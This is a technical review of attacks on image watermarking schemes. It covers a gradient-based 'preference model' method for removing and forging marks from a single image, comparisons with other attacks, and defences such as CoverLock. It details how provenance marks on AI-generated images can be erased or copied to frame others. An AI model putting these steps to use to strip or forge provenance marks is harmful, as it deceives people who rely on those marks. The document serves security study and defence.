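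On a real photograph, gradient steps that lower the score would add generic artefacts that the model has learned to penalise, such as ripples, blotchy grain or regular lines. Bob's model was not trained on the owner's pattern or message, so its gradient is no more likely to produce them than the many other patterns that also lower the score. A 100-bit decoder would probably match about 50 bits of the owner's message, but detection requires 74.

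This argument is based on how the method works, not on an experiment. Souček and colleagues always took the residual from a genuine marked image, and a decoder with an odd bias might still accept some artefact by accident. But in this method the marked image supplies the message, and the model separates it from the photograph, so Bob can forge only the message in the image he holds. If the owner gives each customer a different message, Bob can frame the customer whose picture he has, but he can't rewrite the bits to frame someone else.

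### More steps, fewer bits, more damage

Souček and colleagues measured how the number of gradient steps affected results on four watermarking schemes, using 100 marked pictures for each. For removal, they calculated PSNR between the cleaned picture and the original before marking.

| Steps (removal) | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 38.8 dB |
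| 100 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 37.0 dB |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 34.6 dB |
| 300 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 33.3 dB |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 31.2 dB |

Souček and colleagues write, based on an example picture, that the watermark is almost completely gone after 50 steps. It may be almost invisible by then, but the decoders still read between 83% and 100% of the bits correctly, so an attacker who stopped when the pattern had faded from view would usually fail. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detection threshold for the 256-bit MBRS is about 65%, and the average drops below that only somewhere between 300 and 500 steps. Even then, a detector would probably catch many of the pictures, because the average is so close to the threshold.

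The attack removes much more than the watermark, as the PSNR column shows. PSNR falls throughout, whereas it would rise with each step if the attack subtracted only the mark, because the picture would get closer to the original. Dong and colleagues measured a PSNR of about 41.5 dB for pictures marked with CIN and MBRS. If the marks in Souček and colleagues' tests were similarly faint, even the 50-step pictures were further from the originals than the marked pictures had been. By contrast, when Voloshynovskyy and colleagues denoised a marked portrait in 2001, the PSNR rose slightly.

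For forgery, the attacker wants high bit accuracy instead, and PSNR again reflects only the size of the pasted residual.

| Steps (forgery) | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 39.3 dB |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 37.4 dB |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 35.0 dB |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 33.4 dB |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 31.3 dB |

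Most of the gain comes in the first 50 steps. Going from 50 to 500 steps adds at most 8 percentage points of bit accuracy, while the typical change to a pixel value grows from about 3 grey levels to 7. That is only 2.5 times the change for ten times as many steps, so the later steps must be smaller or partly undo one another.

MBRS behaves like the four-pixel detector after one step. A copy made with 50 steps already matches 75% of the bits on average, well above the threshold, while the picture it came from still matches 83%. Forging a watermark is normally harder than removing one, but it can be easier when the attacker has a marked image and the decoder accepts weak marks.

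Abud and colleagues ran the removal attack independently and varied the size of each step instead of the number of steps. They measured the damage with LPIPS, a learned measure of perceived difference that equals 0 for identical pictures. For nearly every scheme, bit errors rose steeply between an LPIPS of about 0.12 and 0.20, and beyond that the decoder did no better than chance. The transition is much sharper than in Souček and colleagues' figures, perhaps because making steps larger has a different effect from adding more of them, or because LPIPS and PSNR weigh the same damage differently. A sharp transition is a risk for an attacker without a detector, because an edit that is slightly too weak can leave most of the message in place.

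Across a range of settings, the preference model still caused more bit errors for a given amount of visible change than the other attacks in that comparison, which included JPEG compression, blur and noise. It also did well on two automatic ratings that don't use the original picture. Such ratings may stay high even if a lake has lost its ripples, as long as the result still looks like a good photograph.

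### Computing cost

Fifty steps took six seconds per image on a Quadro GP100, an older workstation graphics card, with code that hadn't been specially optimized for speed. At that rate, 500 steps would take about a minute. The transfer attack with 50 surrogates took far longer, though it ran on different hardware.

The model only has to be trained once, and a forger only has to run the search once. After extracting a residual, he can resize it and add it to any number of pictures without running the model again. Because the attack never queries the detector, an operator can't slow it down by limiting access.

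### What the attack assumes about the watermark

The method works only as far as the target watermark fits these assumptions:

- The watermark is an additive pattern on a finished picture, so that a clean version exists and small changes to the pixels can restore it.
- The pattern is faint, like the artificial patterns in the training pairs. A stronger mark takes more steps to remove, and each of them costs some natural detail.
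- The pattern looks unlike natural content. A mark that imitates the picture's own grain, much as Su and Girod recommended, gives the model little to separate.
- For forgery, the decoder must read the pattern in the same way wherever it finds it.

The decoder matters more for forgery than the encoder. An encoder may adapt its pattern to each picture, which thwarts attacks that average many marked images, but Bob takes a complete pattern from one image. According to Souček and colleagues, Video Seal's encoder adapts strongly to the picture while its decoder depends little on it, so the decoder can still detect a pattern made for one photograph in another. Dong and colleagues found the same tendency in other schemes that accept copied marks, where the decoders' internal features varied much less with the picture than with the message.

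Suppose we change the four-pixel detector so that it looks for the pattern $+a$ in pictures with an average brightness above 0.4, and $-a$ in darker ones. If Bob copies the pattern from the picture with brightness 0.5 into the one with brightness 0.3, it has the wrong sign and the detector rejects it. Removal still works, because flattening the alternation leaves no pattern of either sign to detect.

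The attack assumes that a watermark is a pattern added to the picture, which isn't true of in-generation marks. Souček and colleagues exclude schemes such as Tree-Ring for this reason, since they affect which objects appear in a picture and where, and the attack can't move objects. *CSGuard* (2026) proposes another in-generation mark and reports a removal test against it. The attack reduced detection from 100% to 6.25%, but the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text prompt, fell from 0.3135 to 0.2485. The attack apparently prevented detection by damaging the picture's content, since there was no separate pattern to remove. The test was probably small, as the percentages would fit a set of just 32 pictures. The main experiments also used a very strict false positive rate of one in ten billion, which makes any mark easier to remove.

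## October 2025 to October 2026: which watermarking schemes the attack works against

In their main test, Souček and colleagues ran 500 gradient steps on 100 photographs marked with each of four schemes: the academic designs CIN (2022) and MBRS (2021), Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Video Seal.

Forged watermarks had an average bit accuracy of 1.00 for CIN, 0.83 for MBRS, 0.61 for TrustMark and 0.83 for Video Seal. After removal, the averages were 0.82 for CIN, 0.64 for MBRS, 0.60 for TrustMark and 0.49 for Video Seal. The attack therefore forged the CIN, MBRS and Video Seal watermarks well, but completely removed only Video Seal's. These averages don't show how often the attack would change a detector's result.

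### From bit accuracy to verdicts

Whether a given accuracy is enough for detection depends on the length of the message, which is 32 bits for CIN, 100 for TrustMark and 256 for MBRS and Video Seal. Abud and colleagues list 30 bits for CIN, but this makes little difference, because a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million needs 28 matches out of 30 or 30 out of 32. A shorter message would not change the verdicts for Video Seal either, since even at 100 bits an accuracy of 0.83 would be enough for detection and 0.49 would not.

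The table shows each average as a number of matching bits. It also gives a rough estimate of how many images a detector would flag at a false-positive rate of one in a million, assuming each bit independently has the average chance of being correct.

| Scheme | Matches needed | Matches after forgery | Forgeries accepted | Matches after removal | Cleaned images still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
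| CIN | 30 of 32 | 32 | nearly all | 26 | about 6% |
| MBRS | 167 of 256 | 212 | nearly all | 164 | about 36% |
| TrustMark | 74 of 100 | 61 | under 1% | 60 | under 1% |
| Video Seal | 167 of 256 | 212 | nearly all | 125 | almost none |

Watermarks are easier to remove from some real photographs than from others, so individual results will vary more than this estimate assumes. The extra variation would raise the figures for CIN and TrustMark.

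Removal failed most clearly on MBRS. The average cleaned image still matches about 164 of the watermark's 256 bits, an accuracy of 0.64. An unmarked image matches that many only about four times in a million. The average cleaned image is three bits short of detection when the threshold allows one false alarm in a million. If the owner accepted one in 100,000, the threshold would drop to 163 bits and the average image would be detected.

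TrustMark's 0.61 is only slightly lower than 0.64, but it is measured over 100 bits, and nearly 2% of unmarked images match at least 61 of 100 bits by chance. A forger would need 13 more correct bits, 74 in total, to pass at a false positive rate of one in a million. Even at one in a hundred, the threshold is 63, so 61 matches would fail.

CIN kept the highest bit accuracy after removal, but most of its cleaned images should still pass as unmarked because its message is so short that the detector can allow only two errors. This result also depends on the false positive rate. At a rate of one in a thousand, the threshold falls to 26 matching bits, and the detector would probably flag more than half of the cleaned images.

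All of these figures rely on the coin-flip model of unmarked images, which two later tests support. Abud and colleagues ran TrustMark's decoder on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not perfectly fair and independent, but the model's detection rates were close to the measured ones for false positive rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Dong and colleagues ran MBRS on 50,000 unmarked photographs at a threshold of one in a million. They got no false alarms, and the match counts closely followed the binomial curve.

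Reading a watermark's exact message requires more correct bits than detecting whether an image is watermarked. TrustMark can add an error-correcting code, and one common setting repairs up to five wrong bits out of 100. Souček and colleagues' 50-step images already had five wrong bits on average, so the attack would often have made the message unreadable long before it made the watermark undetectable. The code would also make forgery harder, because a forger would have to get 95 bits right instead of 74.

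### Why CIN and TrustMark give opposite results

CIN adds much the same pattern of scattered green dots to every picture, and its decoder recognises the pattern wherever it appears. A forger can therefore move the pattern to another picture without making it harder to read. After 50 steps, the decoder could read both the forged watermark and the original almost perfectly.

Souček and colleagues suggest that CIN is so hard to remove because it changes the image a great deal and carries few bits. The second reason is more convincing. Dong and colleagues measured almost the same PSNR, about 41.5 dB, for images marked with CIN and with MBRS, so the two marks have about the same total energy. CIN spreads that energy over 32 bits and MBRS over 256, so each of CIN's bits gets about eight times as much. The green dots may still be easier to see, because PSNR doesn't measure where a change falls.

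The preference model removed TrustMark watermarks but failed to forge them. Removal brought the accuracy down to 0.60, so the model must have found and disrupted most of what the decoder reads. But pasting the residual onto another image gave an accuracy of only 0.61. Souček and colleagues suggest that both the encoder and the decoder depend heavily on the picture, so a pattern made for one photograph works poorly on another.

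They also ran a baseline that supports this explanation. Someone with access to the encoder can have it mark a plain grey image and then subtract the grey, which gives the exact residual without estimation. This residual scored 1.00 for CIN, 0.80 for MBRS and 0.83 for Video Seal when pasted onto photographs, but only 0.54 for TrustMark. The preference model matched or exceeded these scores on all four schemes using one ordinary marked photograph. However, the grey residuals were very faint, averaging 52.9 dB, and a stronger copy of TrustMark's might have scored somewhat better.

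### Comparison with other attacks

Souček and colleagues compared their forgeries with those of three published methods:

- **Image averaging** subtracts the average of a set of unmarked images from the average of 100 marked ones, and treats what is left as the watermark.
- **Warfare** trains a network to add the owner's mark to any picture. A second network tries to tell the results from genuine marked images, and the first learns to fool it. In this test it had 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images.
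- **DiffPure** adds a little noise to one marked image and has a diffusion model clean it up. Its inventors meant it as a defence against adversarial examples. Souček and colleagues turned it into a forgery method by pasting the difference between the two images onto a new one.

| Forgery method | Marked images used | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image averaging | 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 26.2 dB |
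| Warfare | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 39.6 dB |
| DiffPure | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 26.6 dB |
| Preference model | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 31.3 dB |

Averaging works when the watermark pattern is the same in every image. It beat the preference model on MBRS but failed on Video Seal, whose encoder varies the pattern. Its score of 0.59 on Video Seal means that 151 bits matched, well below the 167 needed.

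Warfare made the least visible forgeries, so it is fairer to compare it with the preference model's 50-step run than with the 500-step run. After 50 steps, the preference model's forgeries had a PSNR of 39.3 dB, nearly the same as Warfare's. At that distortion, the preference model did about as well as Warfare on Video Seal and better on the other three schemes, using a thousandth as many marked images.

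DiffPure is the closest competing method, because it also needs only one marked image and no detector. At a false positive rate of one in a million, its average forgery passes for the same three schemes as the preference model's, but it does more damage to the image. DiffPure's residual is 1.7 times as large as the preference model's after 500 steps and more than four times as large as the preference model's after 50 steps. The preference model's forgery already passes for all three schemes at 50 steps.

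For removal, Souček and colleagues replaced Warfare with CtrlRegen, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator fine-tuned to rebuild a picture without its watermark while keeping the content.

| Removal method | Marked images used | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image averaging | 100 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 26.3 dB |
| DiffPure | 1 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 25.4 dB |
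| CtrlRegen | 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 24.4 dB |
| Preference model | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 31.2 dB |

DiffPure did slightly better than the preference model at preventing detection. It reduced MBRS to about 143 matches, compared with 164 for the preference model, and both are below the detection threshold of 167. CtrlRegen left 179 matches, so the average MBRS image would still be detected, and averaging left Video Seal's watermark almost intact. The preference model's advantage is again image quality.

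All four decoders still read at least 99% of the bits after the marked images passed once through the autoencoder of the diffusion model that DiffPure used.

### Tests by other researchers

Dong and colleagues repeated the forgery on three collections of photographs, using one marked image and a threshold of one in a million. They reported success rates only with a defence in place. One defence was a classifier trained to recognise pasted residuals, and a forgery counted as successful only if it passed both the watermark detector and the classifier. The success rate without the classifier would therefore have been at least as high.

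Between 87% and 96% of the forgeries on MBRS passed both checks, depending on the collection, as did 79% to 87% of those on CIN. These rates agree with the original results and show that high average bit accuracy does lead to false verdicts. The third scheme, VINE, is a 100-bit design from 2025, designed to survive AI image editing. Between 14% and 26% of the VINE forgeries passed, but it is unclear from the figures whether the detector or the classifier stopped the rest.

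The broadest evidence on removal comes from Abud and colleagues, who averaged each attack's results over all the schemes that carry a message. The preference model was among the three most efficient attacks, causing many bit errors for little visible change. The others were TrustMark-RM, a removal tool from TrustMark's developers, and SADRE, which rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model. Other attacks removed more of the watermark but altered the picture more, and the most destructive used a large diffusion model to redraw the image. Rotation defeated many schemes that survived other attacks, because their decoders are built to read an upright pattern.

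*Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) used the attack in a test of tracing leaks. A provider gives each customer a copy with a different mark, and several customers pool their copies to hide who leaked the picture. With five colluding customers and the preference-model attack, the provider could identify exactly those five in 72.5% of trials with VectorMark, the paper's own scheme. The rate was 10.5% with ChunkySeal, a 1,024-bit scheme from Meta, and zero with TrustMark and Video Seal. The zeros are weak evidence about the preference model's effect, because TrustMark and Video Seal also scored zero when ten customers averaged their copies without any further attack.

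### The keyed Broken-Arrows scheme

Gesny and Giboulot asked in 2026 whether the neural schemes improve on older ones. They compared TrustMark and Video Seal with Broken-Arrows, which Furon and Bas designed in 2008 for a public watermark-breaking contest. They tested removal on 200 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, scaled every mark to 42 dB and set the false positive rate at one in a million.

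Broken-Arrows has no neural network. It works as follows:

1. The encoder applies a wavelet transform, which splits the picture into detail at several scales, and keeps 60,492 of the resulting coefficients.
2. A secret key defines 128 directions in this space. Projecting the coefficients onto them turns the picture into a point with 128 coordinates.
3. The key also defines 50 cones around the origin of the smaller space. The encoder finds the cone nearest to the picture's point and pushes the point as deep inside it as the distortion limit allows.
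4. The detector computes the same projection and reports a watermark if the point lies in any of the cones.

To compare the schemes fairly, Gesny and Giboulot gave the neural ones a cone as well. They took the decoder's raw outputs as a vector $r$, treated the expected message as a secret direction $k$ of length 1, and measured the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lvert r^{\top}k\rvert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

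If unmarked images give vectors that point in all directions equally often, the probability that one falls inside the cone by chance is

$$P_{FA}=1-I_{\cos^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{M-1}{2}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of outputs and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that statistical software can compute. At one in a million, the vector must lie within about 62 degrees of the secret direction for TrustMark's 100 outputs and within about 73 degrees for Video Seal's 256. Because of the absolute value, the detector also catches an image whose message an attacker has flipped completely.

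They grouped the attacks by what the attacker can use. The preference model belongs to a class they call oracle attacks, which use some other measure in place of the detector's answers. (The oracle attacks of the 1990s queried the detector itself.) It was compared with one other attack in this class, a simplified version of Watermarks in the Sand. That attack shrinks the picture, passes it repeatedly through an autoencoder, enlarges it again and then swaps patches of the result into the picture, using PSNR to decide when to stop.

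The preference model was the more efficient of the two against TrustMark. For attacks that kept the image at 28 dB or better relative to the marked image, it made TrustMark the easiest of the three schemes to defeat. It was less efficient against Video Seal and had no effect on Broken-Arrows.

The secret key is probably not enough to explain the last result. The preference model does not use the detector, so a key in the detector does not affect it, and the copy attack of 2000 defeated keyed marks with a plain noise filter. The shape of the mark may matter more, because a signal spread over tens of thousands of wavelet coefficients could look more like natural texture than like the ripples, grain and lines that the model learned to penalise. Gesny and Giboulot did not test these explanations separately.

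Broken-Arrows is not safe from removal in general either. The autoencoder attack damaged it badly, because compressing and rebuilding the picture wipes out the medium-sized detail that holds the signal. Against attacks that kept the picture at 35 dB or better, Broken-Arrows was the most secure of the three schemes, but Video Seal held up better when the attacker could accept more damage to the picture. Gesny and Giboulot suggest moving the signal to coarser detail, though this risks visible artefacts.

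Broken-Arrows, the older scheme, had a larger lead when attackers had more access. An attacker with the full detector could defeat TrustMark and Video Seal every time with changes of about 60 dB, so small that rounding to whole pixel values nearly erases them. Even an attacker with the secret key needed changes ten times as large, about 40 dB, to defeat Broken-Arrows. When attackers had only yes or no answers and 2,000 queries, the gap was nearly 15 dB, or a factor of more than five.

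These comparisons leave out rotation and cropping, which neural schemes usually learn to withstand. They also cover only removal, so they don't show whether an attacker could copy a Broken-Arrows mark.

### Why TrustMark and Video Seal changed places

Video Seal was easier to erase than TrustMark in the original test, but Gesny and Giboulot found the opposite using the same attack. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the reversal.

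The switch from bit accuracy to verdicts does not by itself explain the reversed order, even though Video Seal needs a smaller share of correct bits to be detected. Video Seal still failed first in the original test. After 100 steps, its bit accuracy was 0.64, just below its threshold, while TrustMark was at 0.86 and easy to detect. TrustMark reached its threshold only after about 200 steps.

The strength of the marks is a better candidate. Gesny and Giboulot scaled both to 42 dB, whereas Souček and colleagues describe no such adjustment and apparently used each scheme as its developers released it. Scaling up Video Seal's mark would make it harder to remove if it is normally the fainter one, and there is some evidence that it is. When ten colluding customers averaged their copies in *Beyond Bit Matching*, the result had a PSNR of 50.8 dB with Video Seal and 42.4 dB with TrustMark, which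 means the typical pixel change was 2.6 times as large with TrustMark. This is only an indirect measure of the marks' strength, because averaging cancels whatever differs between the customers' marks.

The detectors differed as well. A bit count treats weak and strong outputs alike, while the angle gives more weight to strong ones. If the attack leaves Video Seal with a few strong, correct outputs among many weak ones, the angle could detect a mark that the bit count misses. Gesny and Giboulot also corrected for correlation between a decoder's outputs. The images came from different collections too. Gesny and Giboulot gave each image its own random message, while Souček and colleagues used one message for all the images of a scheme.

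The two studies answer different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. The original shows what happens to the schemes as released, which is closer to what an attacker would meet, while the later one shows which scheme makes better use of a fixed amount of distortion. Marking the same pictures at both strengths and running both detectors on them would show how much each difference matters.

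### Marks built into an image's layout

These results do not apply to semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring, because those watermarks affect an image's content and layout, and the attack changes only fine patterns in the pixels. Researchers have removed Tree-Ring's watermark with surrogate detectors, but forging it requires a different approach.

The forger runs his own diffusion model backwards on one marked picture to estimate the noise it was generated from, which contains the watermark. He then generates a new picture from that noise with any prompt he likes, and the owner's detector recovers the same rings. Like the preference-model attack, this needs one marked image and no access to the detector, but it produces a new picture instead of marking a photograph the forger already has. A slower variant can start from an existing picture. According to *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic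 Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026), regenerating the image through a substitute model was the only approach that had forged semantic marks without access to the owner's system.

In *Forging Tree-Ring*, Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) reproduced this attack as a student project on free cloud hardware. They watermarked images from Stable Diffusion XL and used the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the forger's model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in all six genuinely watermarked images, none of the six unmarked ones and five of the six forgeries. Each forgery took about five and a half minutes. The experiment confirms that the attack works outside its inventors' laboratory, but six trials are too few to show how often, since the result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%. All six trials used the same watermark key.

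### Two alternatives from 2026

Two newer removal methods use the growing number of public watermarking tools instead of a model of clean photographs. One of them, *ProxyEraseAgent* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), runs a watermarked image through a collection of public decoders and uses the three that respond most strongly to guide a search through combinations of compression, slight warping, regeneration and gradient edits. The attack succeeded on 94.8% of images across 11 open schemes, even though the collection never included the decoder for the scheme under attack.

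Success here was defined unusually generously, however, as making at least 10% of the bits wrong with little visible change. That would defeat a system that must recover the whole message through a light error-correcting code, but a 100-bit detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million can still detect the watermark with 26% of the bits wrong. The average error was 37%, so many of the attacked images would probably also evade such a detector. Yao and colleagues did not include the preference model in their comparison.

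The other method is even simpler and puts a second watermark on top of the first. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which scheme marked a picture, with 88% to 95% accuracy, and then applied the most damaging second mark. This cut bit accuracy by 25% to 48%. A second Video Seal mark overwrote the first almost completely and left the attacker's message in its place.

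Re-watermarking needs no gradients, but for most post-hoc schemes it requires the encoder of the scheme under attack. An attacker can easily get the encoder for an open scheme but may be unable to get it for a closed one, whereas the preference model requires no part of the scheme. Abud and colleagues also found that applying most neural post-hoc schemes a second time removes the first mark, though schemes with a secret key can keep it if the second mark uses a different key.

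### Open and deployed systems

Souček and colleagues, Abud and colleagues, Gesny and Giboulot, and Dong and colleagues all tested the preference model on publicly available schemes. Dong and colleagues say that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have built watermarks into their AI products, but they tested only published academic schemes. None of the four groups reports a result for SynthID or any other closed system.

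SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, the type the attack targets, but the results for open schemes aren't enough to predict how well the attack would work on it. The same attack forged CIN's watermark perfectly and TrustMark's hardly at all, probably because their decoders differ in how much they take the image content into account. An outsider can't determine this from a watermarked image.

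## 2026: watermark designs that resist copying and removal

In a 2025 paper, Souček and colleagues advised designers to train decoders to reject marks copied from another picture. In September 2026, Dong and colleagues published a way to measure how readily a scheme accepts copied marks, along with a defence for schemes that accept them.

Inspecting a single residual is not enough to tell whether the encoder fitted the watermark to the image. The residual often shows faint outlines of the image, but Dong and colleagues found that these can be reproduction errors that play no part in decoding. When they averaged five residuals carrying the same message, most of the outlines disappeared, and in the easily forged schemes a common pattern remained.

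### Residual transferability

To test a scheme, Dong and colleagues mark $s$ clean images $x_1,\dots,x_s$ with the same message $c$ and average the exact residuals:

$$\bar w_s=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\big(f(x_i,c)-x_i\big).$$

They add this average to unrelated images, run the decoder and count the bits that match $c$. If $\bar a_s$ is the average share of matching bits over 100 target images and five messages, the residual transferability is

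$$\mathrm{RT@}s=\max(2\bar a_s-1,\,0).$$

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

A real forger couldn't run this test, because he doesn't have the clean originals. The test uses exact residuals, so its score reflects the scheme itself, while an attack's success also depends on how well the attacker estimates the pattern. In the 2025 tests, the preference model's copies of MBRS marks matched 83% of the bits. Exact residuals matched 99% in Dong and colleagues' tests, so a better estimate would probably make MBRS even easier to forge.

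The table gives their scores for residuals averaged over 100 images. The last column shows the share of bits that a detector needs at a false positive rate of one in a million.

| Scheme | Transferability | Copied bits read correctly | Message length | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 1.00 | 100% | 30 bits | 93% |
| VINE | 0.99 | 99% | 100 bits | 74% |
| MBRS | 0.98 | 99% | 256 bits | 65% |
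| HiDDeN | 0.28 | 64% | 30 bits | 93% |
| RivaGAN | 0.08 | 54% | 32 bits | 94% |

Averaging makes little difference. With the residual of a single image, the first three schemes still score at least 0.94 and RivaGAN stays at 0.08.

A scheme with a low score can still be unsafe, because the detector's threshold depends on message length. HiDDeN's score of 64% is far too low to pass with a 30-bit message, but if a 256-bit scheme had the same score, about a third of the copies would pass, assuming independent bits.

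### Why some decoders reject copied marks

Dong and colleagues first checked whether training explained the gap between HiDDeN and MBRS. They varied the training images, the message length, the loss weights and the simulated distortions. The scores changed a little, but HiDDeN still scored low and MBRS high.

The networks' architecture mattered much more. HiDDeN's encoder copies the whole message to every position in the picture and combines it there with the local image features. Its decoder keeps a map of features across the picture and averages them only at the end. Dong and colleagues retrained HiDDeN without the copying step, without the late averaging, and without both. These versions scored 0.23, 0.31 and 0.985 respectively, compared with 0.21 for the complete version. Either part alone therefore keeps most of the protection.

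RivaGAN's encoder instead has an attention layer that adapts the embedding pattern to each picture. When Dong and colleagues replaced this layer with a fixed pattern, RivaGAN's marks became easy to copy too.

They also added HiDDeN's two parts to the schemes that are easy to forge. The table shows each scheme before and after the change, with residuals averaged over ten images.

| Scheme and change | Transferability | Own marks read correctly | PSNR of marked images |
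|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN, both parts removed | 0.26 to 0.98 | 99.8% to 100% | 28.2 to 41.5 dB |
| MBRS, both parts added | 0.99 to 0.12 | 100% to 96.4% | 42.3 to 27.1 dB |
| CIN, both parts added | 1.00 to 0.10 | 100% to 93.4% | 41.6 to 21.7 dB |
| RivaGAN, fixed pattern | 0.07 to 0.95 | 97.7% to 98.2% | 42.1 to 42.1 dB |

The change protects MBRS and CIN from copying but degrades image quality too much for practical use. The typical change to a pixel value rises from about 2 grey levels to 11 for MBRS and 21 for CIN. VINE failed to train with the two parts. RivaGAN's attention layer looks more promising, because removing it left the PSNR the same, but Dong and colleagues did not try adding it to another scheme. They also trained all the versions in this table without simulated distortions, so the results don't show whether the altered schemes would survive compression or cropping.

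The easily forged versions learned to read messages after training on relatively few images, while the others needed many more. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut. A pattern that ignores the picture is the easiest solution for the two networks to learn, and ordinary training does not push them away from it.

### CoverLock

Redesigning and retraining a scheme is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built CoverLock, an addition that leaves the encoder and decoder as they are. It computes a string of bits $b(x)$ from the image, which should stay the same under compression but differ between pictures:

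1. DINOv2, a public image-recognition network, divides the image into 256 patches and describes each one with 1,536 numbers. CoverLock takes the mean and standard deviation of each number over all the patches.
2. A small trained network condenses these statistics into 512 numbers.
3. CoverLock projects the result onto fixed, mutually perpendicular directions, one for each message bit. A positive value, or zero, gives a 1 and a negative value gives a 0.

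CoverLock combines this code, $b(x)$, with the message, $c$, by XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The encoder embeds the result, $p=c\oplus b(x)$, instead of the message. At detection, the decoder reads $p$, and CoverLock recomputes the code from the image it receives and XORs it with $p$ to recover the message.

If a forger copies the mark onto another image $y$, the detector applies the wrong code and gets

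$$p\oplus b(y)=c\oplus b(x)\oplus b(y).$$

The message is wrong wherever the two images' codes differ. Take the four-bit message 1011 and a picture with the code 0110. The encoder embeds $1011\oplus0110=1101$. The forger copies this onto a picture with the code 1100:

| | Genuine image | Forged image |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the decoder reads | 1101 | 1101 |
| Code of the image | 0110 | 1100 |
| Message after XOR | 1011 | 0001 |

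The forger has copied the mark perfectly, but only two of the four message bits match, as one would expect from guessing.

The same step can also damage a genuine message. If compression changes the last bit of the genuine picture's code, so that it becomes 0111, the detector gets 1010 and the last bit of the message is wrong. In general, if the decoder misreads a share $e$ of the embedded bits and a share $h$ of the code bits has changed, the message has an error rate of

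$$e+h-2eh,$$

assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. The last term is there because two errors in the same place cancel.

Dong and colleagues therefore trained the small network to give an image and its distorted copy the same code and to give different images different codes. Other loss terms make each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 and keep the bits independent of one another. If the codes behave like fair coin flips, the XOR doesn't change the false positive rate, so the owner can keep the old threshold. They trained the network on about 95,000 ordinary photographs and no watermarks, and the same network works with every scheme of up to 256 bits.

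### Forgery tests and the cost to genuine images

Dong and colleagues compared CoverLock with two other defences on three watermarking schemes, CIN, MBRS and VINE. One was their own classifier for pasted residuals, trained on exact residuals. The other followed a hash-dependent method that Lu and colleagues published in 2005 and 2006, one of the first content-bound watermarks. The table gives the share of forgeries that passed, averaged over the three schemes and three collections of photographs.

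| Source of the copied pattern | Classifier | Media hash | CoverLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact residual of one image | 12.2% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| Average of 100 marked images | 14.2% | 26.8% | 0.015% |
| Preference model, one marked image | 65.4% | 1.56% | 0.06% |

The classifier failed mainly because it had learned to recognize exact residuals. The preference model's residuals look different, so most passed. Retraining the classifier on them might help until attackers found another way to estimate the pattern.

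The two-decade-old media hash stopped nearly all the preference model's forgeries, but more than a quarter of the forgeries made by averaging passed. Dong and colleagues attribute this to cleaner residuals. Bias in the hash may also contribute. If some of its bits have the same value in most photographs, averaging 100 marked images leaves a pattern that matches the typical hash, and therefore many targets. CoverLock's training discourages this kind of bias.

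Both content-bound defences also make genuine marks harder to read. Dong and colleagues measured bit accuracy under noise, blur, JPEG compression, cropping and changes of brightness and contrast, and averaged the six results:

| Scheme | No defence | Media hash | CoverLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 99.4% | 84.1% | 94.6% |
| MBRS | 92.6% | 81.4% | 89.4% |
| VINE | 91.6% | 83.1% | 87.8% |

Almost all of the difference between the two defences comes from how stable their codes are. The distortions changed 14.6% of the media hash's bits but only 4.2% of CoverLock's, while the decoder misread 7.4% of the embedded bits in both cases. From these rates, the error formula predicts bit accuracies of 80% for the media hash and 89% for CoverLock, close to the measured values for MBRS.

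Losing a few percentage points of bit accuracy can matter a great deal for a short message. CIN's detector requires 28 correct bits out of 30. After JPEG compression, CoverLock lowers CIN's bit accuracy from 96.3% to 91.5%. If errors were independent, the share of genuine images that the detector recognises would fall from about 90% to 53%. MBRS can tolerate more errors because its message is longer. With the largest version of CoverLock, the detector still accepted about 92% of genuine MBRS images.

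### Attacks on the binding itself

None of the forgers in these tests knew about the defence, and Dong and colleagues say that attacks aimed at the binding remain to be studied. CoverLock has no secret key, so someone with CoverLock and the scheme's encoder and decoder could read the message from one image and write it correctly into any other.

A forger without the encoder could try to change the target picture's code. MBRS's detector accepts a watermark if at least 167 of its 256 bits are correct, so a perfectly copied watermark passes if the source and target codes agree in at least 167 places. The codes of unrelated pictures agree in about 128, so the forger would have to change at least 39 bits of the target's code without visibly altering the picture. Neural networks such as DINOv2 are vulnerable to the same pixel-gradient methods as watermark decoders. The forger could also look for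 a target that already resembles the source.

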